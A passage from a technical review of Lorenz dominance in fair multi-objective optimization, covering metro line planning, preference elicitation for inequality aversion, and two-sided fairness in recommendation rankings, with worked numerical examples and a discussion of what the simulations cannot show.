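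No value of $\lambda$ gives Pareto dominance, although they describe varying it as moving between Lorenz and Pareto dominance. At $\lambda = 1$ the entries are the sorted amounts, so the test is rank dominance, which removes (1, 3) when (4, 2) is available, although both are Pareto-efficient. A planner who wants to see every Pareto-efficient option, perhaps because one group has a prior claim to good service, can't do so by raising $\lambda$.

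For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, if a change gives a worse-off group $g$ and takes $l$ from a better-off group without altering their order, the entry at the better-off group's rank changes by $(1-\lambda)g - l$. The change is therefore an improvement only if the loss is at most $(1-\lambda)$ times the gain. For example, going from (2, 6) to (4, 5) gives the worse-off group 2 and takes 1 from the better-off group, so it is an improvement if $\lambda$ is at most 1/2.

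An ordinary progressive transfer, in which the loss equals the gain, is therefore an improvement only when $\lambda = 0$. For example, B = (3, 4, 5) dominates A = (2, 4, 6) at $\lambda = 0$, but neither dominates the other at $\lambda = 0.01$. Transport lines rarely differ by exact transfers, so this matters less in practice.

In the experiments, low values of $\lambda$ gave higher Sen welfare and high values gave a larger hypervolume. In one example, the lines for $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ started in the same cell and ran in similar directions, but their stations were in different places.

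### Very unequal options that remain

Raising $\lambda$ only adds options to the list, so it can't help planners who find it too permissive even at $\lambda = 0$. Michailidis and colleagues give the example of (8, 0) and (3, 4), whose running totals are (0, 8) and (3, 7). Neither dominates the other, so a line that gives one group everything and the other nothing stays on the list. They call this a limitation of the criterion when one benefit is very large.

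They respond by changing which lines the memory keeps. One version of the program takes the remembered line with the largest total, divides that total equally, and drops the lines furthest from the result. If we ignore a step that rescales the benefits, the equal division for these two lines is (4, 4), which is much closer to (3, 4) than to (8, 0). Another version aims for the average of all the Lorenz-efficient results. With ten groups in Xi'an, this version did about as well as the original on Sen welfare (0.80 against 0.81), while the equal-division version scored only 0.56 and kept nearly as many policies as the Pareto method. So the equal target did not produce more equal lines when there were many groups. Michailidis and colleagues suggest the equal-division version for planners who want many different options and the averaging version for those who want a few fair ones.

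Neither version changes the criterion, so a planner who is sure that (3, 4) is better than (8, 0) has to add this judgment.

#### Weights that depend on rank

One way to add Lorenz dominance as a goal is to maximize a generalized Gini function. The function ranks (3, 4) above (8, 0) if a unit for the worse-off group has more than 4/3 the weight of a unit for the better-off group. Sen welfare gives the worse-off group's units three times the weight, so (3, 4) scores 6.5 and (8, 0) scores 4. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer trained neural networks to maximize a generalized Gini function in 2020.

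A policy that maximizes a generalized Gini function is always Lorenz-efficient, and the program has to learn only that one policy. But someone must choose the weights before training, and the planner then sees one option instead of a list. Michailidis and colleagues prefer their approach partly because it lets planners see the options before deciding what they care about.

#### Stated preferences

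Planners often can't provide weights. Karsu, Morton and Argyris (2017), in *Capturing Preferences for Inequality Aversion in Decision Support*, describe a heating and air-conditioning firm in Turkey whose manager had to assign tasks to staff with different experience. The assignment with the least total work was extremely unfair, and the one that most reduced the busiest worker's load could add a lot of work overall. In their experience, managers agree that both fairness and efficiency matter but can't write a formula that balances them. Some may also not want to, because people could be unhappy to learn exactly how much they count.

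Karsu and colleagues ask the planner to choose between two lists, which is easier, and work out what follows from the choice. They assume that the planner's welfare function does not depend on who gets which amount, increases with each amount, and always gives a mixture of two different lists a higher value than the worse of the two.

Suppose the planner prefers (4, 3) to (2, 6), a pair that generalized Lorenz dominance can't rank. We can then infer, without asking, that the planner also prefers (2, 6) to (8, 0.5). Suppose instead that (8, 0.5) were at least as good as (2, 6). Since order doesn't matter, (0.5, 8) and (3, 4) would then both be at least as good as (2, 6). A mixture of 40% of the first and 60% of the second is (2, 5.6), which would have to be better than (2, 6). This is impossible, because it gives one person less and the other the same.

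The same reasoning applies to the metro example. A planner who prefers (3, 4) to (8, 0) must also prefer (1.5, 6), the midpoint of (0, 8) and (3, 4), to (8, 0). This conclusion is new because (1.5, 6) has a smaller total than (8, 0) and doesn't dominate it.

The conclusions that can be drawn from a planner's stated preferences depend on which welfare functions are allowed. Without stated preferences, sums of concave functions and the wider class that Karsu and colleagues use both lead to generalized Lorenz dominance. With stated preferences, the two classes can lead to different conclusions. If a planner prefers (2, 7, 8) to (3, 4, 8) and uses a sum, the third person's 8 cancels out, so the planner must also prefer (2, 7, 1) to (3, 4, 1). But a planner who adds up the smaller amount in each pair of people gives the first two lists 11 and 10, and the last two 4 and 5, so the preference reverses.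 Karsu and colleagues allow such planners because people may care about the gaps between individuals.

Ignoring who gets what makes the calculation harder, because every reordering of a list could in principle lead to new conclusions, and a list for ten people can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Karsu and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the sorted lists and, in some cases, a few swaps of neighboring entries. After each answer from the user, their program derives all the conclusions it can before showing the next question.

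In one experiment, fourteen people ranked ten ways to divide gift vouchers among three nephews or nieces. Generalized Lorenz dominance rules out only one of the ten, (70, 105, 160), which (85, 95, 155) dominates. It does not rank (95, 95, 110) against (50, 75, 230).

### Recommendations that serve users and producers

A ranking of songs or job candidates affects both the users who see it and the producers, such as the musicians or candidates, whom it presents. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, a 2021 article mostly by researchers at Facebook, measures a user's utility by how well the recommendations match the user's tastes, with more weight on the top positions. A producer's utility is the exposure their items get. The article draws one generalized Lorenz curve for users and another for producers. A ranking is Lorenz-efficient if no other ranking does better on one curve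 without doing worse on the other.

To choose among these rankings, the program maximizes a sum of concave functions of everyone's utility. One parameter sets the balance between users and producers. Each side also has its own parameter, $\alpha$, which sets how much priority its worse-off members get. If both values of $\alpha$ are below 1 and both sides have some weight, the result is always Lorenz-efficient.

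The article contrasts this approach with rules that were common at the time, such as giving each item exposure in proportion to its total value to users. Suppose eleven listeners each value a different song at 1, and ten of them also value the eleventh listener's song at 1/2. With one recommendation each, showing everyone their favorite gives every listener a utility of 1 and every song the same exposure. But the eleventh song's total value is 6 and each of the others' is 1, so the proportional rule gives it 6/16 of all exposure. The other ten listeners then sometimes get their second choice, which lowers their utility to 0.84 each. Exposure also becomes less equal and the worst-off producers lose, so no gain for producers justifies the listeners' loss.

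#### Equality at zero

A dating site recommends its users to each other, and both people benefit from a good match. One rule for such sites maximizes total utility minus a penalty for inequality. The article proves that if the penalty is large enough, this rule can reduce everyone's utility to zero.

Its example has five users and one recommendation each. User 1 could match with users 2 and 3, users 4 and 5 could match with each other, and nobody else is compatible. If the site recommends good matches, user 1 has a utility of 3, users 2 and 3 have 1.5 each, and users 4 and 5 have 2 each. Every match that benefits user 1 gives the same benefit to user 2 or user 3, so user 1's utility is always the sum of theirs. The three can therefore be equal only if they all have zero utility. The site can achieve this by showing everyone people they aren't interested in, and a strong enough penalty for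 inequality makes that its best option. Generalized Lorenz dominance rules out this kind of levelling down.

The proof concerns a constructed case, but a milder form of the problem appeared in Twitter data. The article's test used follower links for about 13,000 users with at least 20 mutual followers each, and treated mutual following as a match. With a large penalty for inequality, the rule could no longer help the worst-off users and only lowered the utility of the others.

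#### What priority for the worst-off costs

Lorenz-efficient rankings can differ widely on the same data. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1, which adds up utility, to −5 raised the combined utility of the worst-off tenth of users from 120 to 280 but reduced total utility from 17,000 to 6,400, a loss about 66 times as large as the worst-off tenth's gain. Users in the worst-off tenth gained about 0.1 each on average, while the average over all users fell from about 1.3 to 0.5.

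Many people who care about equality would probably think this loss too large, but generalized Lorenz dominance does not specify how large a loss is acceptable and leaves the two outcomes unranked.

Here too, the best method depends on how inequality is measured. On listening data from the music service Last.fm, the article's method gave users more utility than the competing methods when the Gini coefficient of exposure was 0.5 or lower. When inequality was measured by the standard deviation instead, the method that directly penalizes the standard deviation performed best.

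### What simulations cannot show

All these programs will sort any numbers they are given, whether or not the numbers measure benefits to people. Michailidis and colleagues also tested their method on a standard problem in which a submarine collects treasure while saving fuel, and it did about as well as the Pareto method. The test is a sensible check that the network can learn, but making treasure and fuel more equal doesn't make the outcome fairer to anyone.

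The numbers in the metro study are percentages of each group's travel demand. Serving 5% of demand may be worth much more to a neighborhood where few people own cars than to one where most do. The percentages also give every group the same weight, however much its members travel. If the transport authority counted trips or minutes saved instead, different lines could be Lorenz-efficient.

The recommendation study has a similar problem. It estimates users' preferences from their past behavior, then treats the estimates as the truth when calculating their utility. This makes sense for comparing ranking methods, but it can't show that anyone was more satisfied. The article acknowledges that its approach depends on comparing utilities between people, and that systems usually observe only clicks or likes, which may not be comparable between users.

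The simulations also do not show whether the people affected would accept the outcome. In the questionnaires and experiments with people, many participants rejected progressive transfers, which the programs rely on to shorten their lists. People might object more strongly when they know which group they belong to. In the example of (4, 2) and (1, 3), the program removes (1, 3), which the second group prefers, and the planner may never learn that this option existed.

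None of the transport or recommendation experiments included a survey of passengers or users. The fourteen people who ranked the vouchers had quantitative backgrounds and judged the options as givers, not recipients.
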